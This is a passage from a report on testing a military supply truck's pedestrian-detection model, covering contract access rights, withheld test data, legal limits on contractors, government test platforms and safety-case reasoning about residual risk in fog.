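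| The model's answers to pictures they choose | Run withheld recordings, blur or mirror pictures, and compare the model with others | Check whether it trained on the same cases, or see which conditions its training data lack |
| The training data as well | Look for duplicates, gaps and wrong labels | Retrain the model, or prove anything about its outputs |
| The full model and the training methods | Use formal verification, design attacks from the parameters, and retrain | Read the model's reasons from its parameters |

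Testers who can test only the whole truck, and not the model inside it, may approve a very bad model. Suppose the model misses 20 percent of people, and the radar independently stops the truck in 99 percent of those cases. The truck then fails in only 0.2 percent of encounters, so it has a 55 percent chance of getting through 299 encounters without a failure. If the truck recorded the model's outputs, testers would find about 60 misses in the same trial.

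The Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing recommends this kind of instrumentation. Unless testers know whether a good outcome came from a good decision or from something else, they can't tell whether it would happen again in other conditions. Instrumentation matters most when they can't test the model separately by giving it images.

Testers who can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs don't have to stage every encounter. They can also use LIME, which involves making many slightly altered copies of a picture, running them through the model and fitting a simple formula to the answers to estimate which parts of the picture mattered. According to the guidebook, LIME works best when the output is a continuous number, so the contract should entitle testers to the model's score for each person, such as 0.62, as well as its final yes or no.

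Testers can keep withheld pictures from the contractor by running a sealed copy of the model on a government computer. If they send the pictures to the contractor's server instead, the contractor has them.

**Training data.** Testers who have the training data may still be unable to examine all of it. Seif and colleagues treat a model trained on a large public collection of images as a grey box because they had no time to view every picture. If the truck's contractor handed over two million pictures, viewing each for five seconds would take nearly 2,800 hours. Testers have to use software to find duplicates and gaps, and check a sample of the labels by eye.

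Some tests require access to the full model. In some diagnostic methods, testers remove one input, retrain the model and measure how much its answers change. This requires the data, the training methods and plenty of computing power, as does measuring how much results vary between training runs. Formal verification and the most efficient attacks require the model's parameters.

### What the contract must secure

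The government gets only the access that it has paid for, and it has to ask early, while several companies are still competing for the contract. Once the contract is signed, only one company can sell access to the truck's model. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to help write the government's first requests for information from industry.

**Data rights.** The government needs a licence that allows testing, as well as a copy of the model. When the US government buys commercial products, it often accepts the supplier's ordinary commercial licence, which can limit use to particular programmes, users or environments (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). If the truck's licence names only the army's truck programme, the navy may be unable to try the model in its own vehicles. The contract should explicitly allow testing, including by government-hired outside laboratories.

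The contractor also can't grant rights or hand over training pictures that it doesn't have. It may have started from a public model that another company trained, and Courtney warns that the licences of such models are often incompatible with commercial or government use. Courtney proposes that every military model come with a list of its components, including any pre-trained parts, their origins and their licences.

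Testers can start with the model card, which describes what the model is for, how well it performs and what its known problems are, and the data card, which describes where the training data came from and how people labelled it. They also need to know how the contractor split its recordings, how it made synthetic images and how each earlier version performed. The Department of Defense says this history can indicate how a system will behave in untested conditions and how much it may change after an update. For example, if the miss rate for crouching people varied between 2 and 9 percent over the last eight versions, the next retraining may raise it even if the current version does well.

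**Instrumentation.** Developers often remove diagnostic equipment before delivery to save weight and power. The guidebook suggests that it may be worth keeping for a learned model, so that engineers can correct the model if retraining makes it worse. The storage needed depends on what the truck records. At 20 pictures a second, a kilobyte of the model's reports for each picture takes 72 megabytes an hour, while the pictures themselves, at a megabyte each, take 72 gigabytes. The contract could require the truck to keep all the reports, and the pictures from ten seconds before and after every stop. This wouldn't preserve pictures of people whom both sensors missed, so the truck should keep everything during trials.

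The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* tells operational testers to work with the programme manager on contract terms. These should cover the developer's computing environment, the training and validation data, the model's structure and parameters, and the training methods, in enough detail for testers to evaluate the developer's reported results. The manual also mentions software emulations, which would let testers run the truck's software without the truck. To confirm that it receives the version it tested, the government should record a digital fingerprint of that version and compare it with the software on each delivered truck.

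**Trade secrets.** A contractor may reasonably fear that its data or methods will reach a rival. The contract can limit access to named testers, bar them from working for competitors for a time, and restrict the most sensitive material to a computer with no network connection. The contractor may be particularly reluctant to share its synthetic data. The guidebook warns that a refusal can lead to longer and more extensive testing.

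It also suggests asking companies for bids at several levels of sharing. Suppose a company would charge $10 million for the truck alone and $10.6 million with the model and training data included. If that access let testers replace 300 track encounters with recordings, and each track encounter cost $3,000, the government would save $900,000 for an extra $600,000. It would also get evidence about the model that it couldn't get otherwise.

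### Who holds the withheld data

Of the four military data sets, only the independent test set is off limits to the developer. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* makes the government's operational testers and the organisations that test how well systems survive attack responsible for withholding it, in coordination with the programme's "trusted agent".

The manual lists the trusted agent's duties but doesn't define the term. The programme manager sets up the role with the test organisations. The agent helps develop and maintain the test data, and helps the testers identify data that the developer hasn't used for training. To do this, the agent has to compare the withheld encounters with the contractor's training data.

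For the truck, the agent might be a government laboratory with no role in building or buying it. The programme manager helps choose the agent, which is a weak point because a manager judged on delivering the truck on time has a reason to prefer an easy test. It would be safer for the agent to report to the test agency and keep a log of everyone who opens the data.

Withheld data is harder to keep from the contractor in trials with the real truck, because the truck's own cameras film the encounters. The contractor's technicians would have the data if they downloaded the recordings that evening, so the agent should collect the recordings first. If the government later releases data from an encounter so that the contractor can repair a fault, it has to stage a new encounter to replace it.

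Governments also withhold test data for civilian systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The manual appears to be still in force, although the Department of Defense became the Department of War in late 2025. The official list *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as recent as July 2026, shows the manual with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no amendments. But programmes may not always have to follow it, because the director of operational testing can approve exceptions for the systems that the director's office oversees. Courtney also reports that a January 2026 memorandum ordered the department to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that aren't in statute. In principle,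 the board could waive the manual's rules on withheld data.

### US legal limits on contractors

Congress has put some of the separation into law. Section 4171 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10* prevents a major weapon programme from going beyond a small initial production run until it has completed operational testing. It also limits what contractors can do:

- Nobody employed by the system's contractor may be involved in conducting that test.
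- A company that has helped develop, produce or test the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating the results. A company whose only role was to test it for the federal government is exempt.
- The director of operational testing may not hire a company that worked on the system as an adviser on its testing. The director can waive this rule by finding in writing that the company will be impartial, and the department's inspector general reviews each waiver.
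- Computer modelling, simulation and the study of documents can't replace the test, even in combination.

The ban on contractor staff has an exception for people whom the department plans to use to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. This makes sense for a mechanic who will travel with the trucks, but the section doesn't say whether an engineer who keeps retraining the model from an office counts as supporting it. If so, the people with the most to gain from a pass could take part in the test. The government could avoid this by letting the contractor's mechanics repair the truck during the trial but excluding its model developers.

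The ban on contractor staff covers only major weapon programmes, so it may not apply to a supply truck. The rule about setting criteria is worded more broadly. Under that rule, the contractor could negotiate a 1 percent miss rate as a condition of payment but couldn't help decide what counts as a miss in the operational trial. A buyer outside the law's scope can write both restrictions into the contract.

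The law also makes each programme fund its own operational test, which gives the programme a reason to keep the test small. For major programmes, the director must first approve the test plan and its projected funding in writing.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom relies more on policy and contracts than on a statute of this kind. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life. Under an older ministry practice, the contractor contributes much of the evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An independent auditor can then examine the safety case.

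This gives the contractor a larger part in the argument than the American law allows it in the final test. It makes good use of the contractor's knowledge, and an auditor can criticise weak reasoning long before a trial. But the auditor may see only the evidence the contractor has selected. In the example of the 30 misses, an auditor who read a report of 18 misses in 1,988 encounters would have no reason to object, so the auditor needs the raw logs as well.

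Independent testers can work for private companies. The British company QinetiQ runs many of the ministry's ranges and trials under a 25-year agreement signed in 2003. The American exemption for companies that only test for the government also allows private testers. In both cases, the buyer has to make sure the testing company has no stake in the product, which is harder when the company also sells military equipment.

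### How much the contractor should test

Contractor testing is usually faster. If the contractor produces a new model every two weeks and a government test takes six weeks, three newer versions will exist by the time the result arrives. The pressure for speed is growing. According to Courtney, the January 2026 memorandum calls for the department to be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but approving software for military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer.

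The contractor also has the experts and the equipment, and the government may struggle to match them. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office's main job is oversight, so this is only indirect evidence about test teams. Still, the government gains little from a contract that gives it the full model if it has nobody who can analyse it.

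The case for independence rests mainly on experience. The hospital sepsis model looked much better in its maker's figures than in the University of Michigan's test. A more serious example is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator allowed Boeing employees to approve much of the aircraft on its behalf, and in a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure. Although the regulator had formal authority over the design, some of its engineers didn't know that Boeing had increased how far a new flight-control function could move the tail at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The function, which used no machine learning, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

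Reducing independent testing can also hide problems. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that a watchdog found staff cuts led to weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls.

A middle course is to share the tests and separate the evaluation. *DoD Manual 5000.101* already tells operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. For the truck, it could work as follows:

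1. The two parties agree on a plan for the track trials, including the definition of an invalid encounter.
2. The contractor's crew runs the trials with government observers present.
3. The truck's logs go to both parties at the same time, before anyone has edited them.
4. Each party counts the misses separately, and they compare their lists.
5. The government runs a smaller test of its own on withheld data.

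Checking a random sample of the contractor's results is a poor substitute for the complete logs. If the contractor has wrongly excluded 10 misses from 2,000 encounters, a government team that rechecks 100 encounters at random has only about a 40 percent chance of finding any of them. Reviewing every excluded encounter would be much more effective and might take an afternoon.

Sharing the tests saves track time and gives the government evidence from thousands of encounters that it couldn't afford to stage. But the contractor knows the test plan in advance and can prepare the model for it, so the government still needs its own test. This test can be smaller if the two parties' counts have agreed so far, but it needs at least 299 encounters if it is the only proof of a 1 percent limit.

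### The division of work for the truck

| Test | Who runs it | Who judges the result | Data | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning and comparing versions | Contractor | Contractor | Training and validation data | Contractor, government testers and trusted agent |
| Measuring a finished version | Contractor and government, separately | Both | Shared test data | Both parties |
| Final test of the model | Test agency, on a sealed copy | Test agency | Independent test data | Test agency and trusted agent |
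| Search for failures in a simulator | Contractor, with some scenarios from the government | Both | Simulated encounters | Both parties |
| Attacks on the model | Independent red team | Government | The model and its training data | Red team and government; the contractor already has them |
| Track trials of the whole truck | Contractor's crew, with government observers | Government, from the full logs | New staged encounters | Both parties |
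| Depot trial | Test agency, with ordinary depot staff | Test agency | New recordings | Test agency and trusted agent, until the government releases a recording for repairs |

The contractor runs most of the early tests, when it needs results quickly and a mistake means only that it has to retrain the model. The test agency runs the final test of the model and the depot trial, because the government will rely on them most when deciding whether to deploy the truck. If the depot trial reveals a serious fault, the contractor repairs the model, repeats its own tests and sends a new sealed copy to the agency. The agency then has to repeat the final test with new encounters, so the government should collect enough withheld data for several attempts before the first.

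## Choosing between contractor and government-provided test infrastructure

The test agency will run the final test on a sealed copy of the truck's model, but it doesn't have to own the computer, the recordings or the software that counts the misses. Government staff can test the model in the contractor's simulator, and the contractor's crew can drive the truck around a government track. Equipment can also change the result. A model that misses 1 percent of people on the contractor's computer may miss nearly 2 percent of the same people on the government's.

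The truck's buyer has four main options. The contractor can test on its own computers, simulators and yard. The government can build a shared platform of computers, data and scoring software that accepts models from many contractors. It can bring the truck to a government laboratory or test range. Or it can hire an outside company with its own equipment.

| | Contractor's equipment | Government platform | Government laboratory or range | Hired tester |
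|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | The truck's real parts, in places the contractor chose | Can use real recordings, but usually runs only the model | The whole truck, in real weather on a range | Depends on what the tester owns |
| Secrecy of test data | Weak, since the contractor's machines hold the data | Strong | Strong, if the contractor can't download the truck's recordings | Strong, if the tester's computers are secure |
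| Comparing vendors | Hard | Easy | Possible, though the weather changes between trials | Easy, if one company tests them all |
| Speed | Hours or days | Days, after a first connection that may take months | Weeks, plus the wait for a place | Weeks, plus the time to agree on a contract |
| Cost to the government | Low | High to build, low for each test | High for each encounter | A fee for each test |
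| Trade secrets | Safest | A copy of the model leaves the company | The truck leaves, but the model can stay sealed inside it | Another company handles the product |

### Trade-offs between the four

Testing on the contractor's own equipment is usually quickest and most closely matches the delivered vehicle, because the lens, the computer and the engineers who chose them are all in one building. However, it makes rival companies hard to compare. For one project, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) planned to select up to ten companies and have each host a live demonstration at its own facilities, including autonomous driving on roads. Under this arrangement, the government doesn't have to build a test course. But if one company drives on a wide, dry road and another on a narrow, wet one, evaluators can't tell whether a difference in performance comes from the vehicles or the roads. They could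 reduce this problem by using the same dummies and scenarios at every site.

A government platform tests every model on the same recordings and counts misses the same way. The US General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, also runs leading chatbots through one set of tests over time, partly to learn whether new versions justify their higher prices. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported this in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study of 13 AI purchases.

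A platform pays for itself only if many programmes use it. Suppose the government spends $400,000 checking each contractor's simulator before it trusts the results. A platform that costs $6 million to build and $100,000 for each model it takes in would save $300,000 a model, so it would take 20 models to recover the construction cost. If upkeep costs $1.5 million a year, the savings from the first five models each year would only cover upkeep. Army officials told GAO that government buyers often overlook upkeep costs because they budget for training a model and forget the infrastructure that supports it afterwards.

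Under guidance from the White House budget office, agencies that evaluate AI independently should use data that the vendor can't access and that resemble, as closely as possible, the data the system will process once deployed. A government test platform can easily keep its data from the vendor, but realistic data are harder to provide because the government has to collect them first.

Hiring a contractor to test systems saves the government from building its own test infrastructure, but the contractor may also sell services to the vendors it tests, so the government has to check for conflicts of interest. The Pentagon has worked with Scale AI on ways to test AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* presents this kind of partnership as promising, but recommends that the Pentagon lead more of the testing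 itself instead of relying on vendors or one-off evaluations.

A buyer can also use a cheap test arrangement to choose which vendors go on to an expensive one. Officials on Maven, a Pentagon programme that finds potential targets in satellite and aerial images, told GAO that they gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their products before committing to larger purchases. For the truck, the government might pay five companies $200,000 each to run their models on the same withheld recordings, then take the best two to the track. At $3,000 an encounter, a track trial of 299 encounters costs about $900,000. Screening five companies and testing two trucks on the track would cost $2.8 million, compared with $4.5 million for testing all five on the track. However, screening on recordings could eliminate the company with the best truck.

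### What the existing platforms supply

The US Army designed Project Linchpin to cover the whole life of a model. *Project Linchpin* (Patel and Anderson, 2024) lists its planned parts: stores of government data, labelling, a secure place to train models, verification, delivery to units in the field, and feedback from use. Bharat Patel, who led the project, called these "all the boring parts of AI" in DefenseScoop's *Army rethinks its approach to AI-enabled risks via Project Linchpin*. Breaking Defense reported that companies could also bring in models they had built elsewhere, which the Army would retrain or check in an environment it controlled. The Army hoped this would keep out poisoned data and hidden malicious code.

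The project did not yet have all the equipment its plan called for. It already had more than a million labels through its partnership with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), but the test tools were still in progress, and cloud storage and computing power were listed as "highly desired".

Linchpin's present form is unclear. In October 2025, Brigadier General Kevin Chaney said that the Army would probably rename it but would not abandon the capability. *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army also planned to fold it into its next-generation network. In April 2026, GAO still used the old name and described a Linchpin contract for test and evaluation services. Colonel Chris Anderson, who presented the project with Patel in 2024, has since become project manager for data and AI in the Army's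 network organisation. He names the Army's data as a main part of what the Army can offer companies (U.S. Army, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). The truck's buyer would have to ask the network organisation which Linchpin services it could use.

**JATIC.** Linchpin's test tools were to come from JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. JATIC is mainly a collection of software libraries that testers install on their own computers, so it can work in any of the four arrangements. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation from 2024, lists tools that do the following:

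- imitate sensor faults and other natural changes to a picture
- attack a model with altered inputs
- split a collection into training, validation and test data without skewing the subgroups
- use a model's outputs to find labels that are probably wrong
- draw heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced an answer

For teams without a platform, the office offered RAVEN, which adds storage, experiment records and control of several processors at once. JATIC tests only models, and began with image classification and object detection. These suit the truck's camera model, but JATIC doesn't cover the truck's radar or brakes. Several of the tools were already open source, so the contractor and the government could run the same ones and compare results. Users needed a military, government or affiliated research centre email address to get the full set. The list may have changed since 2024.

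**MYSTIC DEPOT.** In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose an evaluation harness, software that gives an AI system tasks, records its answers and scores them. The agencies wanted one design that would work on unclassified networks, in classified clouds and on air-gapped computers, which have no outside connection, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*. They also wanted it to simulate failing networks, run attacks automatically and serve many programmes rather than one.

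The request also calls for testing whether people and AI together do better than either alone (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). Testers would compare all three arrangements and measure the users' workload. Proposals were due on 24 March, and the agencies do not appear to have announced a winner since. The truck's buyer can therefore adopt the list of requirements but can't yet plan on using the harness.

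**The NIST evaluation.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already launched its service for testing models on withheld data, the AI Technology Evaluation, or AITE. The road map from NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits a private data set and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. When the service launched in July 2026, it had three tests:

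| Test | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reading images used to control quantum dots, tiny devices that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking images of variations in human DNA | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

The last measure combines misses and false alarms into one score, with a chosen weight for each. NIST's *AITE Overview* listed one example model at launch, and NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gave August as the start of the evaluation period. The service is still in the first of four phases, in which NIST will accept very few additional tests and models, though it eventually wants hundreds of tests.

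The truck's buyer could apply as a data provider, but NIST intends to choose early applicants by how easily it can add their tests and how useful those tests would be. NIST also publishes results with the models' names. In its *AITE FAQ*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret. However, the road map lists adequate security for such data as a goal for the finished service, so a buyer with sensitive depot recordings should find out what protection exists now before sending any.

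### Faults that appear after a move

A model can fail on government equipment for reasons unrelated to how well it detects people. The easiest faults to notice are those that stop it from running. For example, the contractor's program might download a missing library each time it starts, which works in the office but fails on an air-gapped network. The usual remedy is a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan*, written for a different test, sets requirements for building and running containers, a standard format for inputs and outputs, and conditions for network access.

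Differences in data format are more dangerous because the model keeps running. Most digital pictures store each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, but some software reads blue first. If the government's program supplies them in the wrong order, an orange safety jacket turns bright blue. The model may still detect most people, and the testers may attribute the misses to the model rather than to the colour order.

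A slower processor can also change which images the model receives. Suppose the contractor's computer processes all 20 images the camera takes each second, while the government's processes only 8 and skips the rest. The tracking software waits for three reports in a row, which now take at least 0.25 seconds instead of 0.1. At 10 metres per second, the truck travels another 1.5 metres before it brakes. A government computer faster than the truck's would hide a real delay. The National Academies found that computing hardware varied dramatically across Air Force platforms, which made fitting AI processors slow and expensive. They recommended fewer, standard configurations, partly to reduce the number that need testing.

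A product may depend on a distant server without the buyer realising it, and may fail when the network connection drops. The truck might send ambiguous pictures to a larger model at the contractor's office and get an answer in a tenth of a second, but at a remote depot the answer might take ten seconds or never arrive. The National Academies warned that many commercial tools for maintaining models assume a constant, fast connection, which most Air Force units would not have in a conflict. Testers can check for this dependence by unplugging the network cable during a trial. They should leave it unplugged for several weeks, because some software keeps running until it needs to renew its licence.

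Some of the government's recordings may be classified, so the developer may never have seen anything like them. Patel told DefenseScoop that a vision model made for Europe would not work unchanged in the Indo-Pacific, because even the trees are different. The US disaster agency FEMA used a model to find damaged buildings in aerial images, and its officials expected errors on images from regions outside the model's training data.

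Failures on classified test data are hard to fix because engineers without security clearance can't view the data. If the truck's model misses 30 people in classified recordings, someone with clearance has to work out what the misses have in common and describe it to the contractor in unclassified terms, such as "people in deep shade under broad-leaved trees". The contractor can then stage similar scenes elsewhere.

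Testers can separate the effects of new equipment from those of new data by changing one at a time:

1. The contractor runs the model on 2,000 shared recordings and saves every score.
2. The government runs the same model on the same recordings, using its own equipment.
3. The two parties compare the scores picture by picture and trace any differences.
4. The test agency runs the withheld recordings only after they have explained the differences.

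If the model misses 20 people in the first step and 36 in the second, the move has added 0.8 percentage points to the miss rate. If the agency had gone straight to the withheld data and measured a miss rate of 4 percent, it could not have known how much of that was due to the model. Processors round numbers slightly differently, so the parties should allow for tiny changes in the scores, but they still need to examine any change that turns a detection into a miss.

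### What a shared platform leaves out

A platform can compare vendors fairly only by giving them all the same input, but real products differ in their inputs. Suppose one company's truck has an expensive, sharp camera and another's has a cheap one. If the platform shrinks every picture to the same size, a distant person who fills 34 pixels in the sharp camera's picture now fills 17. Both models get the same test, but the first company loses the advantage its customers would pay for. Testers can avoid this by mounting both cameras side by side, staging each encounter once and giving each model its own camera's pictures. That costs more, because every new camera needs new recordings. The differences between products' inputs will also make it hard to meet the requirement that MYSTIC DEPOT give no systematic advantage to any vendor or architecture.

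A ranking of models can also differ from a ranking of trucks:

| | Camera model misses | Radar fails when the camera has missed | Truck misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.5% | 20% | 10 in 10,000 |
| Company B | 0.9% | 1% | 0.9 in 10,000 |

A platform that ran only the models would rank Company A first. But Company A's truck would miss ten times as many people as the government allows, because fog that hides people from its camera also affects its radar. Company B's truck would meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. Screening by recordings could therefore eliminate the best truck. The government can lower this risk by using the recordings only to reject models that fail to meet their own limit by a wide margin, and sending the others to the track.

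Sometimes the product doesn't fit the test platform. The first AITE tests supply text and images and require text output, while the truck's model takes only images and returns bounding boxes. The contractor could write a converter, but the test would then evaluate the converter as well as the model. NIST also cautions against expecting results on its current tests to carry over to new data or tasks, so the truck's buyer could learn very little from a high place on NIST's public leaderboard about how well the model detects people in a depot yard.

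Leaderboards also encourage companies to improve whatever the platform measures. The MYSTIC DEPOT request asks for "gaming resistance". Withholding test data makes gaming harder, but it can't correct a badly chosen measure. If the platform counted a detection as correct even when it came two seconds late, contractors would have no reason to make their models faster. CDAO's testers concluded from their own programmes that the first metrics a team chooses will not be the right ones. The government should expect to revise the scoring, and should keep the raw outputs so that it can rescore old model versions without running them again.

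### Whether the government has enough capacity

In 2023 a National Academies committee reported that the US Air Force was not prepared for the continuous cycle of retraining, testing and redeployment that AI requires. The service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI or adding it to major programmes, and the committee knew of no ready-made commercial product that would meet the Air Force's needs for training infrastructure. One speaker told the committee that Air Force testers were "not classically trained" for the work. These findings cover only the Air Force and predate both MYSTIC DEPOT and AITE.

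More recent evidence suggests that the shortages continue, although it mostly concerns other equipment. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) reviews test facilities in its annual report. In the fiscal 2025 edition, *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more outdoor range space and better connections between ranges, and says that modern weapons have far outgrown the available airspace. It recommends permanent test areas where several uncrewed systems can operate together, with dedicated radio frequencies and instruments to record the tests. It also recommends a credible synthetic range for testing both the software and hardware of autonomous systems.

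Most of the chapter is about aircraft, missiles, ships and satellites. Testing a supply truck requires a track and a depot, which are easier to find than a corridor for hypersonic missiles, so the shortage of test staff is more relevant here. DOT&E says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis. After recent cuts to the test workforce, it plans to study which skills are missing.

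GAO found similar problems in civilian agencies and the Pentagon. Officials at all five agencies it studied had difficulty choosing methods to test AI and reported limited access to specialists such as data scientists. NIST officials said that well-defined, universal tests don't exist yet because AI services are so varied and complex. GAO also found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined required officials to record what they learned. FEMA staff noticed that their damage model confused different types of dwelling and told the vendor, but didn't document the problem for other users. All four agencies agreed to start requiring such records.

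In October 2026, the U.S. Army extended a test range initiative to National Guard sites in Indiana, giving makers of commercial drones more places to test. The same month it opened Project Gatekeeper, which aims to speed up the security approval that companies need before they can offer software to the Army. The Army plans to use frontier AI models for the security tests soon (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). The project could shorten a contractor's wait to connect a model to a government platform, which can take months, but it is too new to have shown how much time it saves. Its security tests also don't measure how many people a model fails to detect.

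When track time is short, the government has to choose which of the truck's tests to run on the track. Suppose five programmes share it and each gets two weeks in turn. At 30 encounters a day, ten working days allow 300 encounters. The truck needs 299, so losing a single day to a broken dummy would leave the test incomplete, and the next turn would not start for another eight weeks. The government should therefore test early versions with recordings and simulators, save the track for a version that has passed those tests, and book a spare week before it signs the contract.

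## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

When the government decides whether the truck can be deployed, it has results from the withheld recordings, the track, the simulator and the depot. However good these results are, some risk to people remains. The automotive standard ISO 26262 calls this residual risk and defines it as the "risk remaining after the deployment of safety measures" (quoted in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). Someone with authority has to accept or refuse that risk.

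### A safety case for the truck

A safety case sets out a claim, the argument for it, the evidence behind each step and the doubts that remain. Engineers call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) has them search for defeaters systematically and record how they answered each one, so that readers see more than the favourable evidence.

Suppose the government has added fog to the truck's operational design domain, and the contractor claims that the truck will hit at most one person per million hours of driving there. The contractor supports this claim with the earlier calculation, which multiplies 10,000 encounters by failure rates of at most 1 percent each for the camera and the radar to get at most one collision.

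| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt left open |
|---|---|---|
| People are in the truck's path at most once per 100 hours | Gate logs and yard camera footage | Forklift drivers may start cutting in front of the truck |
| The camera model misses at most 1 percent of them | 299 withheld encounters with no misses | Only 15 of these were in fog |
| The radar misses at most 1 percent of the people the camera misses | 299 track trials with the camera model disabled and no misses | All the trials were in clear weather |
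| The truck stops in time after a report | Track trials on dry and wet gravel with the truck's own computer | The brakes will wear |

The second and third steps each have 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both hold could be as low as 90 percent. A reader who saw only the table's middle column might miss this.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes three kinds of doubt from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby and adds a fourth. The truck's case could raise all of them:

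- Evidential doubt is about the quality or amount of evidence, such as the 15 fog encounters.
- Deductiveness doubt is about gaps in the logic. If the contractor left out the last row of the table, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because detecting a person doesn't stop a truck.
- Interior doubt is about a step that is logically valid but wrong in the conditions of use. The radar's clear-weather results may say little about the people whom the camera misses in fog.
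- Contextual doubt, the addition, is about the world outside the system, such as the forklift drivers.

A real safety case is much longer. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for a learned model that detects pedestrians for automatic emergency braking in a simulated car. It follows a six-stage method from the University of York that covers scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends in its own argument, and the whole case rests on 34 pieces of evidence, even though the researchers kept the operational design domain as small as they could. They also found that using simulated training data particularly limited the value of the negative examples, those without a pedestrian. For the truck, this would weaken any claim about needless stops.

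Weaknesses can be hard to see in a long safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems' safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. The people preparing it had generally assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and about 40 percent of the hazards were still marked as open. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* treats personal bias as a separate possible defeater. It also acknowledges that calculating confidence in a whole case is still a research topic, and that engineers often settle for a word such as "adequate".

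### Four responses to the missing fog tests

The model missed no one in 15 fog encounters, but its miss rate in fog could still be as high as 18 percent. If the radar fails to detect 20 percent of the people the camera misses, the truck could miss up to 3.6 percent of people in fog. Fog accounts for 500 of the 10,000 encounters, so the truck could hit 18 people per million hours in fog alone. The true figure may be far lower, but the evidence doesn't rule out 18.

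| Choice | Main cost | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run more fog tests before release | About $850,000 and a year and a half | Whether the radar fails when the camera does |
| Release the truck but ban driving in fog | Late deliveries on foggy mornings | Whether anyone can enforce the ban |
| Limit the truck to 15 km/h in fog | Slow deliveries and new tests at that speed | The miss rate in fog |
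| Refuse the truck | Crewed convoys continue | The truck's performance in fog |

The government needs 284 more fog encounters to reach 299. If the depots have ten foggy mornings a year and a crew can stage 20 encounters on each, this will take about a year and a half. Even if the camera missed nothing in all 299, its true miss rate could be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, if the radar still failed in 20 percent of the cases the camera missed, collisions in fog alone would reach the limit of one per million hours. The crew should therefore test the radar separately on the same mornings.

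**Banning the truck from driving in fog** narrows the claim to fit the evidence. It also removes 15 encounters from the camera's test, leaving 284, so the testers need 15 more in other weather to support the 1 percent limit. They can stage those in a day. Enforcing the ban is harder. If depot staff keep the truck out of 95 percent of fog encounters, the remaining 25 could still cause 0.9 collisions per million hours, nearly the whole allowance. A sensor that stops the truck when visibility is poor would be more dependable than a rule that staff must enforce, but it would need its own test.

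**A lower speed** lets the model report a person much later and still leave room to stop, when there is less fog in between. On wet gravel, with its own slow computer, the truck needs about 30 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 6 metres from 15 km/h. In the earlier example of a dark jacket in fog, the jacket and the fog differ in brightness by about 65 steps out of 255 at 30 metres, and by 134 at 6 metres. A slow collision is also less likely to kill. The government therefore has good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but it still doesn't know how many people the model will miss.

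The government could accept a higher miss rate at the lower speed. A limit of 10 percent would need only 29 fog encounters without a miss, which a crew could stage in two mornings. But if the radar failed in 20 percent of the camera's misses, that limit would allow ten slow collisions per million hours, so the government would have to rewrite its claim in terms of injuries instead of collisions.

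Suppose 50 trucks would drive a total of 100,000 hours a year and replace convoys in which two drivers die each year. In the worst case above, the trucks would hit about two people a year in fog, and some would survive. A buyer who followed positive risk balance, a principle described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), would compare these deaths and injuries with those under human driving, and might release the truck even without a ban.

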